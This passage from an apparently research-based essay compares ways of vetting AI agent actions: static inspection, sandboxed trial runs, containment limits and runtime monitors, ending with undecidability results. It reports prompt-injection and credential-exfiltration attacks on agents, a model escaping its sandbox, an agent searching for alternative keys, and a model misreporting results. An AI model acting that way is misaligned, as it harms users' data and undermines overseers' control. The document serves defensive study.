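A sandbox can, however, closely imitate a real machine without containing realistic data, as a virtual machine with an empty home folder does. Caper uses an ordinary container, but it can tell the two Makefiles apart because it runs the command on the project's actual files. The 2026 taxonomy reports that, among benchmarks testing similar risks, the more realistic ones consistently find more unsafe behaviour. If the same holds for vetting, an unrealistic sandbox will tend to make actions look safer than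 they are.

### Do effects agree with a reading of the text?

In *Lumen-bench*, Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026) had the data to compare static inspection with sandboxed execution. They gave 30 models tools for running an office and asked them to do things that were plainly wrong, such as destroying evidence or leaking medical records. The tools returned made-up results. In 16,822 of 194,400 trials, the models made a call that could have changed something. A judge model read the request, the reply and the calls, and labelled each case.

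The researchers later replayed the stored calls on a mock organisation with 100 job candidates, 50 employees, 100 customers, 30 patient records and a few documents. Each case began with a fresh copy of the organisation.

| Judge's label | Cases | Cases that changed the mock organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful action | 14,499 | 74.2% |
| Harmful action alongside a refusal or objection | 1,441 | 69.3% |
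| Unclear | 197 | 44.7% |
| Defensive action, such as reporting the request | 685 | 97.7% |

The second row supports the argument from effects. In 998 cases the model objected to the request, sometimes explicitly, but still made a call that changed the records. Someone reading only the reply could have mistaken it for a refusal. However, static inspection as defined here also covers the call, and Anthropic's classifier is not given the agent's prose at all. The finding is therefore evidence against trusting what an agent says about its actions, but not against inspecting the actions themselves.

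Overall, the effects agreed poorly with the judge's verdicts. Records changed in 73.8% of the 15,940 cases that the judge considered harmful and in 85.8% of the other 882. The rate was higher among the cases judged not harmful mainly because reporting a request to the compliance department also leaves a record. The replay used recipients to identify such reports, but it classified only 99 of the 669 defensive cases that changed something as nothing but reports. Bonás and colleagues themselves say that a state change is not a label for harm.

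The replay's simplifications account for part of the disagreement. Its delete tool records a deletion even if the named file does not exist. Conversely, when one model tried to exclude trainees from poor backgrounds, the replay excluded nobody because the mock records lacked the attributes the model had named. The same call might have worked at a company whose records included them.

In another case, a user asked Qwen3-32B to exclude all single mothers from a hiring process. The model complied and reported that it had excluded 20 candidates, a number it took from the simulated tool response. Replayed in a replica, the same call excluded the 8 single mothers among the 100 candidates. The replay showed more accurately what the call does, but the call was wrong because of what the user asked for.

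### Agent skills, where researchers have tried both

Skills are the best test of the two approaches, because the same package can be read and run. Supporters of sandboxed execution often cite scanner results like those in *AgentTrap* (Zhuang, Xing and colleagues, 2026). *AgentTrap* contains 91 tasks with a malicious skill and 50 with a harmless one. Ten of the malicious skills came from a public marketplace, and the researchers made the other 81 by adding attacks to popular skills. The best scanner from outside the project flagged 50 of the 91 malicious skills. VirusTotal, a service that passes files through many antivirus engines, flagged none.

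It is not very surprising that VirusTotal detected none of the attacks, because antivirus engines look largely for known files, byte patterns and addresses. Most of these attacks were new and consisted of ordinary-looking steps in a workflow. *SkillsMetric* (2026) also found that static rules work well against attacks that leave traces in a file's structure but poorly against those that depend on meaning.

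Reading can catch more than 50 of the 91. AgentTrap also tested a small language model, GPT-5.4-mini, with custom instructions for reading the same packages. The model flagged 80 of the 91, along with 2 of the 50 harmless skills. The instructions were written by people who knew what kinds of attack had been built, so they may suit this test unusually well. Even so, this method closed most of the gap without running anything.

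AgentTrap did not use trial runs as a detector. It ran the skills to see whether agents would fall for them. Still, the results give a rough idea of how often a run brings an attack to light, if one counts both the attacks that an agent carried out and those that it reached and refused:

| Agent that ran the skill | Carried out | Refused | Attack visible, of 91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, minimal tools | 43 | 0 | 43 |
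| GPT-5.4-mini in Codex | 64 | 2 | 66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, minimal tools | 17 | 30 | 47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 33 | 56 | 89 |

The skills were the same each time, but the number of visible attacks ranged from 43 to 89. In most of the remaining runs, the agent took a path that never reached the attack. A trial run therefore tests both the skill and the agent using it, and a run with no visible attack is weak evidence that the skill is safe with a different agent. These figures also overstate how well trial runs reveal attacks, because the graders knew in advance what each attack would look like.

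#### What the marketplace study confirmed

Liu and colleagues used both methods in sequence. Their text search flagged 4,287 skills, and they ran each one three to five times with varied inputs. Of these, 762 did something that warranted a closer look, such as sending out a planted key, contacting an undocumented address or requesting administrator rights. Two researchers then examined the logs and code of all 762 and confirmed that 157 were malicious. Most of the other 605 were harmless tools whose work resembles an attack, such as password managers and programs for testing a network's defences.

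Only about one in five runtime alarms was correct. The sandbox made the job manageable, but people reached the verdicts by comparing what each skill had done with what it claimed to do. Those verdicts appear to have been sound, since the marketplaces removed all 157 skills.

Liu and colleagues also report that the full procedure was right about 99.6% of the skills it called malicious. The test used 150 malicious skills from the confirmed group and 150 harmless ones that the text search had never flagged. It left out the difficult cases, which were skills that looked suspicious in static inspection but did nothing provably malicious when run.

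#### Results by layer

Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, measured what each kind of evidence adds. They had the same group of language models judge 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills, changing only the evidence. The models always had the skill's contents, and the researchers added the findings of a rule-based scan, the record of a sandbox run, or both.

| Evidence | Malicious skills caught, of 80 | Harmless skills flagged, of 60 |
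|---|---|---|
| Contents only | 54 | 21 |
| Contents and static findings | 28 | 3 |
| Contents and sandbox record | 63 | 5 |
| All three | 68 | 5 |

The sandbox record helped the models catch more malicious skills and flag fewer harmless ones. The static findings made the models much less likely to call anything malicious, and helped only when combined with the sandbox record. A scanner from Cisco, used on its own, caught 73 of the 80 malicious skills but also flagged 33 of the 60 harmless ones.

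This is the strongest direct evidence for trial runs on skills, but the study probably overstates how well they work. Half of the malicious skills in the wider collection came from a benchmark that includes a generated attack only if its behaviour has already appeared in a sandbox, so skills that show no malicious behaviour when run were less likely to be tested.

The "sandbox record" also included a model's judgments about the skill. Claude Opus 4.8, a capable model, ran the sandbox with instructions to read the skill, try its safe parts, skip anything dangerous, and note what it had skipped and why. A dangerous instruction that it found and refused could count heavily towards a malicious verdict, even though the instruction was never carried out. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from having a more capable model read the skill, rather than from running it. Truong-Le and colleagues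 did not test Opus on reading alone, which would have separated the two effects. They also ran each skill only once, for at most 300 seconds.

### The skills that did nothing

To check how much their procedure had missed, Liu and colleagues examined a random tenth (413) of the 4,130 suspicious skills that remained after 157 had been confirmed. They labelled 93.2% of the sample "dormant malware", meaning that a sixty-second run had not set off the skill's trigger, such as a delay, a particular kind of machine or something left over from an earlier session. They classed 4.9% as legitimate security tools and 1.9% as attacks they had missed because they needed several sessions to run.

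Taken at face value, these figures are devastating for the sandbox. In whole numbers the sample contained 385 dormant skills, 20 legitimate tools and 8 missed attacks. Multiplying by ten gives about 3,850 dormant skills and 80 missed attacks among the 4,130. The share of malicious skills that the procedure found, its recall, would then be

157 / (157 + 3,850 + 80) = 157 / 4,087 ≈ 3.8%

That is a false negative rate of about 96%. It covers only skills that the text search had flagged, because the researchers did not run the procedure on the rest.

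There are good reasons to doubt the label. Two researchers independently sorted each skill into three categories: dormant malware, legitimate security tool or missed attack. They mostly agreed, but they had no category for a harmless skill that had matched a search pattern by accident. Such skills must have been common, because the search flagged any script that read a stored key or password from the computer's settings or sent data to an outside web address, and almost any skill that uses an online service does both.

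The label also conflicts with other parts of the study. If it were right, about 95% of the skills that the text search flagged would have been malicious, yet the researchers added the sandbox because a text search cannot tell malicious skills from harmless ones. They also say that most of the 605 skills that raised an alarm without being confirmed were harmless. A random tenth of the 4,130 should have included about 60 of those 605, more than 30 of them harmless, but the reviewers classed only 20 skills in the whole sample as legitimate. Chance could explain some of that shortfall. An appendix also describes the number of dormant threats among the unconfirmed skills as "unknown".

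The study does not report any longer run in which one of the 385 caused harm. The evidence that the sandbox missed them is therefore a judgement made without observing any harm, the kind of evidence the sandbox was meant to replace.

The true recall depends almost entirely on how many of the "dormant" skills are malicious:

| Share of "dormant" skills that are malicious | Recall |
|---|---|
| All | 3.8% |
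| Half | 7.3% |
| One in ten | 25% |
| None | 66% |

Some malicious skills act only under certain conditions. One of the confirmed skills downloads a second program only on certain machines and outside office hours, and two others wait for a codeword. Running those two for longer would not expose them if the codeword never came. Even in the last row of the table, the procedure misses a third of the malicious skills.

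A sandbox run is therefore much better at showing that a skill is harmful than at showing that it is safe. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) reflects this difference in its rules. It takes a suspicious finding from a static scan and tries to trigger the behaviour in a disposable sandbox. It confirms the finding if the run reaches the suspicious operation and the record supports the predicted harm. It refutes the finding only if the suspicious code ran under complete monitoring and the harm did not follow. If the agent refuses to continue, the trigger never occurs or the run stops early, the result does not count as evidence that the skill is safe. Under that rule, the 3,525 marketplace skills that raised no alarm would count as cleared only where the suspicious lines had run.

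## The case for limiting what an action can reach

Static inspection and trial runs both produce some wrong verdicts. Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of real overeager actions in its March tests. Even on the most favourable estimate, Liu and colleagues' sandbox procedure missed a third of the malicious skills that went through it. People who favour containment doubt that better checks will ever catch every bad action, so they want to limit in advance the damage a missed one can do.

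Suppose an agent attempts *N* dangerous actions, its checks miss a share *m* of them, and each miss does damage *D* on average. Then

expected damage = *N* × *m* × *D*

Better checks lower *m*, and containment lowers *D*. Halving either reduces the average damage equally, but a better check does not reduce the worst-case damage. In its May 2026 account of containment, Anthropic reports that training and safeguards have steadily made failures less likely, while the possible damage has grown because agents have more access. A year earlier, the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but such access is now routine.

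Attackers can also keep trying. On one prompt-injection benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5–6% of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. A blocked network address stays blocked however often the agent tries it, unless the block has a flaw. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) predicts that withholding passwords and keys will likewise remain protective as agents become more capable. This protection lasts only if the agent cannot find another copy. In Anthropic's incident log, an agent that hit a login error began searching configuration files for other keys to try.

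There is plenty of unneeded access to remove. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one analysis in which accounts on cloud services used only 1% of their permissions, and another in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub had more permissions than they needed. Letting agents choose their own tools doesn't solve this. The paper also cites a study in which 6 of 11 agents, in over 30% of cases, picked a tool with more privileges than the job required.

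### How the limits work

Every system call goes to the kernel, the core of the operating system, and the kernel can refuse it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced a sandbox for Claude Code that relies on this. Commands in the sandbox can change files only in the project folder. They can reach the internet only through a proxy outside the sandbox, which checks the address against an approved list. The same limits apply to any script or program that a command starts, so rewording the command doesn't avoid them. The sandbox needs the network limit because the agent could otherwise send away any file it can read, and it needs the file limit because the agent could otherwise break out of the sandbox and get network access.

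Most commands inside these limits run without a permission prompt, and Anthropic reports that prompts fell by 84%. That figure doesn't measure how much harm was prevented, but fewer prompts probably improve safety, since the testers in Anthropic's August study refused far fewer dangerous commands after they had seen fifty prompts.

Some limits depend on facts not known in advance. Installing a project's packages requires the network, for example, but running its tests afterwards may not. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a sandbox that leaves fixed rules to the kernel and sends only the remaining decisions to a supervising program. The supervisor can detect when the tests start and cut off the network for the rest of the run. If neither the kernel nor the supervisor can decide a case reliably, Sandlock refuses the operation.

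Sandlock can also split a job into stages with different limits. Prompt injection is most dangerous when one agent can read untrusted text and private data and also send messages out. A developer can let one stage read the untrusted text without network access, and give network access to another stage that never reads it.

A virtual machine puts a stronger barrier around the agent because it has its own kernel. Anthropic uses one for Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work, whose users often can't judge a shell command. The machine can access only the folder that the user selected and a settings folder on the user's computer. The user's passwords stay outside the machine, and the agent gets a limited token for the session, which Anthropic can revoke separately. Folders can be read-only, fully writable, or writable without permission to delete.

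Keeping credentials outside the sandbox also lets a builder limit what the agent can do with them. In the web version of Claude Code, the sandbox holds only a restricted credential. When the agent uploads code, a proxy outside the sandbox checks that the upload is going to the branch set for that session, then attaches the real token and forwards the request to GitHub.

### A monitor that rules on each system call

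A fixed limit applies equally to every task, but access that one task requires may be an attack in another. Adding a line to a user's shell configuration file is reasonable if the user asked to change those settings, and suspicious if the user asked for a correction to a help page. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, November 2026) presents a runtime monitor that takes the task into account when it decides on each system call, before the kernel carries it out.

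In one test, an agent has a tool that checks the formatting of a code change but also tries to delete a system file that holds password data. Both the call and its output look harmless. AgentBouncer intercepts the tool's system calls as they occur and reduces each to an operation, a target and, for files, whether the program is trying to read or write. It then looks for an existing answer, first checking whether it has already decided the same request during this job, then whether the request matches one of 60 standing permissions for things that almost any program needs, such as running the system's own utilities. Finally, it checks whether an earlier approval covered the whole folder.

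If none of these gives an answer, a language model decides. It receives the user's task, the tool call, the agent's stated reason for the call, and the access request. As in auto mode, it does not receive the output of earlier tools. The model judges whether the access is safe and whether the task requires it. It refuses anything unsafe, even if the task seems to need it. The less clearly the task needs the access, the more certain the model must be that the access is safe.

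The model blocks the deletion, because checking the format of a code change is no reason to delete a password file. The tool receives an ordinary "permission denied" error and continues with the rest of its work, and AgentBouncer reports the blocked deletion to the agent. Network requests go through a proxy, so the model has access to the full web address and the data being sent.

#### The test

Joos and Pradel took 85 harmful goals, such as stealing data or damaging system files, and tried each in four ways, making 340 attacks. They put an instruction in the task description, gave the agent a malicious tool, planted a harmful script and told the agent to run it, or hid the attack in the project's own code so that running the tests would set it off. In each attack, the agent was also fixing a real software bug from SWE-bench Verified, a public collection with hidden tests that check whether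 a fix works. They also ran the same 85 bug-fixing tasks without an attack to measure how much each defence interfered with the agent's work.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Bugs fixed when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 71.5% |
| Hand-written rules for tool calls (AgentSpec) | 28.8% | 63.5% |
| Classifier that reads each tool call (Llama Guard 4) | 11.5% | 1.2% |
| Model that compares each call with a plan (Drift) | 83.5% | 67.1% |
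| Monitor that stops a program after a harmful event (AgentSentinel) | 33.8% | 76.5% |
| AgentBouncer | 10.6% | 72.9% |
| AgentBouncer's standing permissions alone | 0% | 8.2% |

AgentBouncer let 36 of the 340 attacks succeed. It had no visible effect on bug fixing, since the success rates of 71.5% and 72.9% differ by about one bug in 85. It wrongly refused something in 3.4% of harmless tool calls, but only 0.25% of those calls failed as a result. Many programs can keep working after a refusal. For example, a command that lists files may look up the owners' names in a system file. If AgentBouncer denies the lookup, the command prints the owners' ID numbers instead.

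The results for AgentSentinel show why a monitor has to act before a step takes effect. AgentSentinel recognised many of the attacks but killed the program only afterwards. By then, all of the damage had been done in 24 cases and some of it in 37 more.

AgentBouncer increased the average time for a bug-fixing task from 60 to 108 seconds and raised model costs by 38%, or about a third of a cent. These increases are small because AgentBouncer used the language model to decide only about 8 of the roughly 28,000 requests in a typical task. Using the model for every request would have taken more than 25 hours of model time per task.

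The comparison is less favourable to AgentBouncer than it appears in the table. The attacks came from an existing collection and were not designed to defeat AgentBouncer, so a determined attacker might do better. The comparison also included no modern classifier, such as auto mode, and no ordinary sandbox that limits file and network access. However, most of the 36 successful attacks completed only one step of a larger attack, such as reading a sensitive file without sending it anywhere. When Joos and Pradel repeated the experiment with a different model, 7.7% of attacks succeeded.

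The argument against verdicts also applies to AgentBouncer. A language model makes the difficult decisions, so the monitor will miss some harmful actions, and Joos and Pradel say it offers no formal guarantee. Like a trial run, though, it can catch harm that isn't apparent from the text of a command.

### Two failures at Anthropic

In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tested the company's staff by persuading an employee to start Claude Code with a prompt the researcher had written. The prompt read like routine task instructions, but one step sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude carried out the harmful request 24 times.

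Checks for prompt injection are designed to catch instructions that did not come from the user, but here the user had typed the prompt. A check on whether the user authorised the action has the same problem. Limiting which files the agent can read, or where it can send data, would have stopped the theft regardless of who wrote the prompt. However, the result comes from a single prompt and measures how often the agent complied. A separate classifier with a firm rule against sending credentials out might have caught some of the attempts.

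The other failure happened with the limits in place. Claude Cowork has to contact Anthropic's own servers to work, so they were on its list of approved addresses. An outside researcher reported that a malicious file in the user's folder could get the agent to upload the user's other files to an attacker's account on those same servers. The sandbox's proxy let the data through, as it was designed to, because the destination was on the list.

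Anthropic now regards each entry on its list of approved addresses as permission to use every function at that address, including file uploads to anybody's account, where it had once thought of the list as a set of safe places. It changed the proxy so that requests to its servers must carry the session's own token. Wang and Zheng likewise argue that approving an address is often too coarse, and their sandbox can restrict which pages and types of request a program may use. The builder still has to foresee every dangerous function, because an attacker needs to find only one that was overlooked.

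### Objections and replies

#### Limits block useful work

In its March account, Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability and anything that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. The last row of the AgentBouncer table is an extreme example. The standing permissions stopped every attack but also stopped the agent from saving any change to the project's code. The agent was still credited with fixing 8.2% of bugs, but only because the scoring accepted fixes it had written out without saving them to the project.

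Fixed limits hinder an agent less than that row suggests, though, since no one would give a coding agent a sandbox where it can't edit code. Codex's sandbox lets the agent edit certain folders, and more than nine in ten actions in OpenAI's snapshot stayed inside it. Only the rest needed a reviewer, so a limit can determine which actions need review.

A builder can also set limits for each task. Companies usually give staff access by role because nobody could reissue a person's permissions for every job. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* points out that an agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out the permissions when somebody assigns the task. But the software may misjudge what the task requires. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that a manipulated prompt may ask for broader access than the user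 intended. It recommends judging such systems by the attacks they prevent and also by their mistaken refusals, delays and burden on users, and says the field has not yet agreed on criteria for this.

#### Limits can't separate wanted from unwanted changes

An agent with permission to edit a folder can ruin everything in it. Anthropic accepts this about Claude Cowork, which it designed so that the agent could damage only the selected folder, though for many people that folder contains the work they care about most.

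The usual reply is to make changes reversible, but someone still has to notice that a change was bad, and recovery does not cover every effect. Sandlock can hold a command's file changes separately, show them to the user, and then apply or discard them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* presents a file system that does this for a whole session and also records a snapshot after each command, so an agent can undo one bad command without losing the rest of its work. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a similar recovery system and lists network requests and calls to outside services among the effects that the system cannot reverse.

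#### Isolation hides activity

Companies often install security software on staff computers to detect suspicious behaviour. This software registers Claude Cowork's virtual machine as a single program and can't inspect the activity inside it, so the barrier that protects the computer from the agent also hides the agent from the security team. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve records of events afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. A monitor at the boundary could provide some of the missing information. AgentBouncer, for example, stores a one-sentence reason for each decision its language model makes.

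#### Walls can fail

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) disclosed that a model in limited internal use had got around its sandbox's restrictions and posted its results on a public website. GitHub warns that sophisticated attacks may get past the firewall around its coding agent, Copilot. The firewall covers only programs that the agent starts through its shell tool, not the separate servers that provide some of its other tools.

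Anthropic's reply is that builders should rely on well-tested parts. Across its products, the standard virtual machines and system-call filters held, while the components it had written itself failed, including the proxy in the Cowork leak. When a limit takes effect also matters. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws in Claude Code that let a downloaded project's settings take effect before the user had agreed to trust the project. A limit also offers little protection if the agent can have it lifted. In Claude Code, a program outside the sandbox decides whether each command has to run inside it, and a persuasive injection or a tired user's click can let a command run outside. Anthropic originally ran the whole Cowork agent inside the virtual machine, and nothing could grant an exception. But the product was unusable if the machine failed to start, so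 Anthropic later moved the agent out of the machine and left inside only the code that the agent runs.

Barriers and checks can each fail, which is a reason to use them together. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes companies that do. The software company Gusto tightly restricts its agents' permissions before auto mode makes any decision, and engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, ban the most dangerous commands. These are customer stories on a vendor's website, so they show that the combination is practical but don't measure how much harm it prevents.

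### The old branches again

In the "clean up old branches" case, a token that couldn't delete branches on the shared server would have protected colleagues' work, whether the agent was overeager, mistaken or following an injected instruction. However, GitHub's *REST API endpoints for Git references* says that creating, overwriting and deleting a branch all require the same write permission, so a token that lets an agent upload its work also lets it delete other people's. The limit has to come from another setting, such as the one described in GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets*, which allows only users with a special bypass permission to delete certain branches. This works only if the agent doesn't act through the account of somebody who has that permission. It also doesn't prevent forced overwriting, which can destroy the same work and needs its own rule. Microsoft's *Security, risks,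 and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* describes a broader restriction, under which Copilot's agent can only create, and upload to, branches whose names begin with "copilot/".

None of these limits determines what the user wanted. If the user meant the branches on the server, the limit has blocked a legitimate request, and the user will have to delete them by hand. If the user meant the local branches, the agent can still delete the wrong ones, and a local branch may hold work that exists nowhere else. A recovery system may not help either. AgentRewind does not restore a project's version history when the project is the agent's main working folder, so it would not recover a deleted branch. The agent would have to ask the user which local branches counted as "old".

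## What can be decided in principle

The error rates reported so far are for particular checks, and a better check might have lower ones. For some questions about programs, though, mathematicians proved in the 1930s that no check can be right every time. This limit applies to static inspection and to trial runs, but a runtime monitor can partly avoid it.

### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever, for instance by repeating one instruction. The halting problem is to find a method that correctly determines, for any program, whether it will finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such method exists.

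Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, explains why two obvious ways to test whether a program will finish do not work. One is to run the program and wait, but a program still running after a million steps might finish on the next one. The other is to check whether the program returns to exactly the same state, which would mean it loops forever. But some programs run forever without repeating a state, such as one that keeps writing to new parts of an unlimited memory.

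Turing's proof shows that no method can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will finish or run forever. Suppose somebody has written a program called Halts that always gives the right answer. A programmer can then write another program, Contradict, that runs Halts on Contradict's own code and does the opposite of the result. Contradict loops forever if the result is "will finish" and stops if the result is "will run forever". Halts is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

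Mathematicians call a question *decidable* if some method always answers it correctly in a finite time. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, shows that no question about a non-trivial semantic property of programs is decidable. A property is semantic if it depends only on a program's behaviour and not on how the code is written, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. For example, no method can correctly determine for every program whether it ever deletes a file, although a simple text search can determine whether its code contains the word "delete". The theorem applies to any language that can express every computation, including Python and JavaScript.

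### A program that is safe only if a puzzle has no solution

The case that matters for vetting takes only a few more lines. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines a gatekeeper that must decide from a program's code whether it may run, under a rule such as "never perform a forbidden operation". The operation might be deleting the user's backups. Take any program *M* and write a new program that does two things:

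1. It runs *M* internally, without letting *M*'s own actions take effect.
2. If *M* finishes, it deletes the backups.

The new program reaches the deletion only if *M* finishes. Therefore

new program is safe ⇔ *M* never finishes

A gatekeeper that always judged the new program correctly would also solve the halting problem for *M*. Since *M* could be any program, no such gatekeeper can exist. For example, a program that searches for a solution to a puzzle, and does something forbidden if it finds one, is safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution. Judging the program therefore requires knowing whether a solution exists.

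The new program has to suppress *M*'s actions because *M* might otherwise delete the backups itself and then run forever. In his version of the proof, Evans sends *M*'s file changes to a temporary copy of the file system, much as Tether does in a trial run.

Whether a program is safe can depend on an ordinary mathematical question. Pérez-Acle describes a short program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem when Pérez-Acle was writing, is that no such number exists. The program is easy to understand, but nobody can certify that it will never perform the operation without proving the conjecture. Running it doesn't help much either. Pérez-Acle ran it for up to a million steps, which covered every even number up to 2,000,004, and it did not perform the operation.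 A similar program based on a false conjecture, that every square is below one million, performed the operation at step 1,001.

### Cohen's virus

Fred Cohen applied this kind of argument to computer security. He defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by modifying them to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. In *Cure of Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1984) supposes that a procedure *D* always recognises a virus from its code. His "contradictory virus" runs *D* on itself. If *D* classifies it as a virus, it infects nothing, and if *D* classifies it as harmless, it infects other programs, so *D* is wrong in both cases.

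Cohen thought that detecting viruses by their behaviour fails too. A virus uses the same system services as legitimate programs, so a detector has to tell legitimate uses from illegitimate ones. Even a compiler counts as a virus under his definition when it compiles a new version of itself, and whether it does that depends only on its input. In *Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1987) concluded that detection is undecidable "both by a-priori and runtime analysis" and that isolation was the only provably safe policy at the time. He thought isolation was unacceptable to people who wanted to benefit from one another's work.

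The argument about behaviour proves less than the one about code. It shows that a detector can't always tell a legitimate modification from an infection. A monitor could still prevent every infection by refusing all changes to program files, although this would also stop compilers from working.

Cohen also recognised that somebody can write a detector for any particular virus. His proof rules out a single detector that works for all viruses, because somebody can always write a virus that gets past it. *A Bypass of Cohen's Impossibility Result* (Bergstra and Ponse, 2004) replaces his question with a weaker one about the risk a program poses, which is decidable for a large class of program behaviours.

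### Why a monitor can do more

A monitor can often enforce a rule without predicting what a program will eventually do. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, asked which rules monitors can enforce. One of his examples is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. To enforce it, the monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file and block messages once it has.

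Schneider proved that monitors of this kind can enforce only *safety properties*. A rule is a safety property if every violation happens at a definite point, after which nothing the program does can undo it. For example, "Every request gets an answer within ten seconds" is a safety property, because once ten seconds have passed without an answer, a later one can't repair the violation. If the rule were only that every request eventually gets an answer, it would not be a safety property, because an answer could still come however long the user had waited.

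*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) compares monitors with static analysis, which it defines as any mechanism that accepts or rejects a program before it runs and always reaches a verdict in finite time. The policies that static analysis can enforce exactly are the decidable ones. "Finishes within 100 steps" is decidable, but the puzzle argument shows that "never writes to the boot sector", the part of a disk that starts the computer, is not. A monitor can still enforce the boot-sector rule by stopping a program when it is about to write there, without working out in advance whether it will get that far. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) extends the static analysis result to guards that check a language model's outputs.

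In theory, a monitor can also enforce everything that static analysis can, because it can run the same analysis when the program loads. Hamlen and colleagues still see practical reasons to prefer static analysis for some policies. Static analysis doesn't slow the program down, and it finds violations before the program runs, so there is no partly completed work to undo.

#### Where a trial run belongs

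In a footnote, Hamlen and colleagues count simulating a program and observing it for a finite period as static analysis, provided that the process always ends in a yes or a no. A trial run can therefore count as static analysis even though it executes the program, and its verdict is still a prediction about what the program will do after the observation ends. Liu and colleagues' sixty-second runs of agent skills fit this description. Like reading a skill, running it for a minute requires predicting its later behavior, whereas a monitor continues to observe the skill as it runs.

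The limit matters less when the trial is also the real run, as in Caper. If a command finishes during the trial and leaves nothing running, the gatekeeper only has to judge the recorded effects, with no later behaviour to predict. A skill is harder to clear this way because its user will run it many times, on files that did not exist during testing.

Monitors also have to act in time. Hamlen and colleagues describe a service that lends a resource to one program at a time and cannot take it back. When a program signals that it has finished with the resource, the service lends it to another. To ensure that two programs never use the resource at once, the monitor would need to determine at that moment whether the first program will ever use it again, which is a form of the halting problem. If the monitor waits until the first program does use it again, the service may already have lent it to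 another program. An agent's monitor has the same problem when a step is irreversible and only a later step makes it harmful.

### What evidence can confirm

Pérez-Acle allows the gatekeeper unlimited time and asks what it could ever establish. Every verdict must rest on a *certificate*, a finite piece of evidence that a program can check in a finite time. A certificate that a program deletes the backups, for example, can be the number of steps after which it does so. To check it, the gatekeeper runs the program for that many steps. The results for three rules are as follows:

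| Rule | Can certificates cover every violation? | Can certificates cover every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform the forbidden operation | Yes | No |
| Publish the same output whichever of two secrets the program receives | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

A gatekeeper enforcing a "never" rule will catch every violation if it watches for long enough, but it can't confirm every case of compliance, because the next step could always break the rule. Liu and colleagues' trial runs had the same asymmetry, though longer or more varied runs could have helped. Pérez-Acle's result holds even if the gatekeeper has unlimited time.

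A gatekeeper can certify many safe programs, including any program that contains no instruction for the forbidden operation. But Pérez-Acle proves that a set of rules that never certifies an unsafe program must leave out some safe ones, and gives a recipe for constructing one. The constructed program searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. A certificate would therefore make the program unsafe, and since the rules never certify an unsafe program, no certificate exists. The program searches forever without performing the operation, so it is safe, but the rules can't certify it. It is only slightly longer than the code that checks the certificates, so the safe programs left out needn't be enormous.

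Policy writers can sometimes avoid the problem by requiring the program to do something observable. A run can confirm that a program "publishes a signed statement before acting", because nothing the program does later changes that, but it can't confirm in the same way that the program will never do something.

### Why a leak involves two runs

Suppose a program receives one of two confidential memos and then publishes the number 3. Whether it has leaked anything depends on what it would have published if it had received the other memo. If it would have published 3 again, the number reveals nothing about which memo it received, but if it would have published 4, the number reveals which one. The record of the run is the same in both cases because it doesn't show what the program would have done with the other memo.

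Schneider concluded that no monitor can enforce exactly the rule "this secret must not influence that output". A monitor can enforce a stricter rule that prevents leaks, such as the ban on sending messages after reading a file or Tether's sensitivity labels, but it will then block some harmless messages too. The fake keys that Liu and colleagues planted avoid this difficulty because, if a long random key appears in an outgoing message, the program almost certainly would not have sent those characters without the key.

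A gatekeeper could run the program twice, once with each memo, and compare the outputs. If the program publishes 3 in one run and 4 in the other, that confirms a leak. But if it publishes 3 in one run and nothing so far in the other, the second run may still publish 3, or it may never publish anything. Under Pérez-Acle's definition, which ignores timing, the first case is compliant and the second is a leak. The gatekeeper can't always tell them apart, however long it waits, so it can't confirm every leak or every case of confidentiality.

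Changing what a program can see may remove the need to decide how it would behave. Hamlen and colleagues consider a folder that contains a file whose existence is secret. No monitor can decide whether an arbitrary program behaves as it would if the file were absent. But somebody can alter the program so that the folder listing it receives omits the file. The altered program can't react to the file, and it works as before if it would have ignored the file anyway. Keeping passwords outside an agent's sandbox works for the same reason.

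### What changes with a time limit

Most real systems stop a program after some time. If the rule covers only the first *T* steps, whether a program follows it is decidable, because the gatekeeper can run the program for *T* steps and check what it did.

Reading the code is a faster way to reach the same answer for many programs, but Pérez-Acle proves that it can't be faster for all of them. Given any checker, a programmer can write a short program that runs the checker on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The program has time to do this if the checker finishes well before step *T*. A checker that is always right must therefore take *T* steps on this program, up to a constant factor, which is about as long as running the program in a sandbox. A pre-check that is faster on every program must sometimes give a wrong answer or none.

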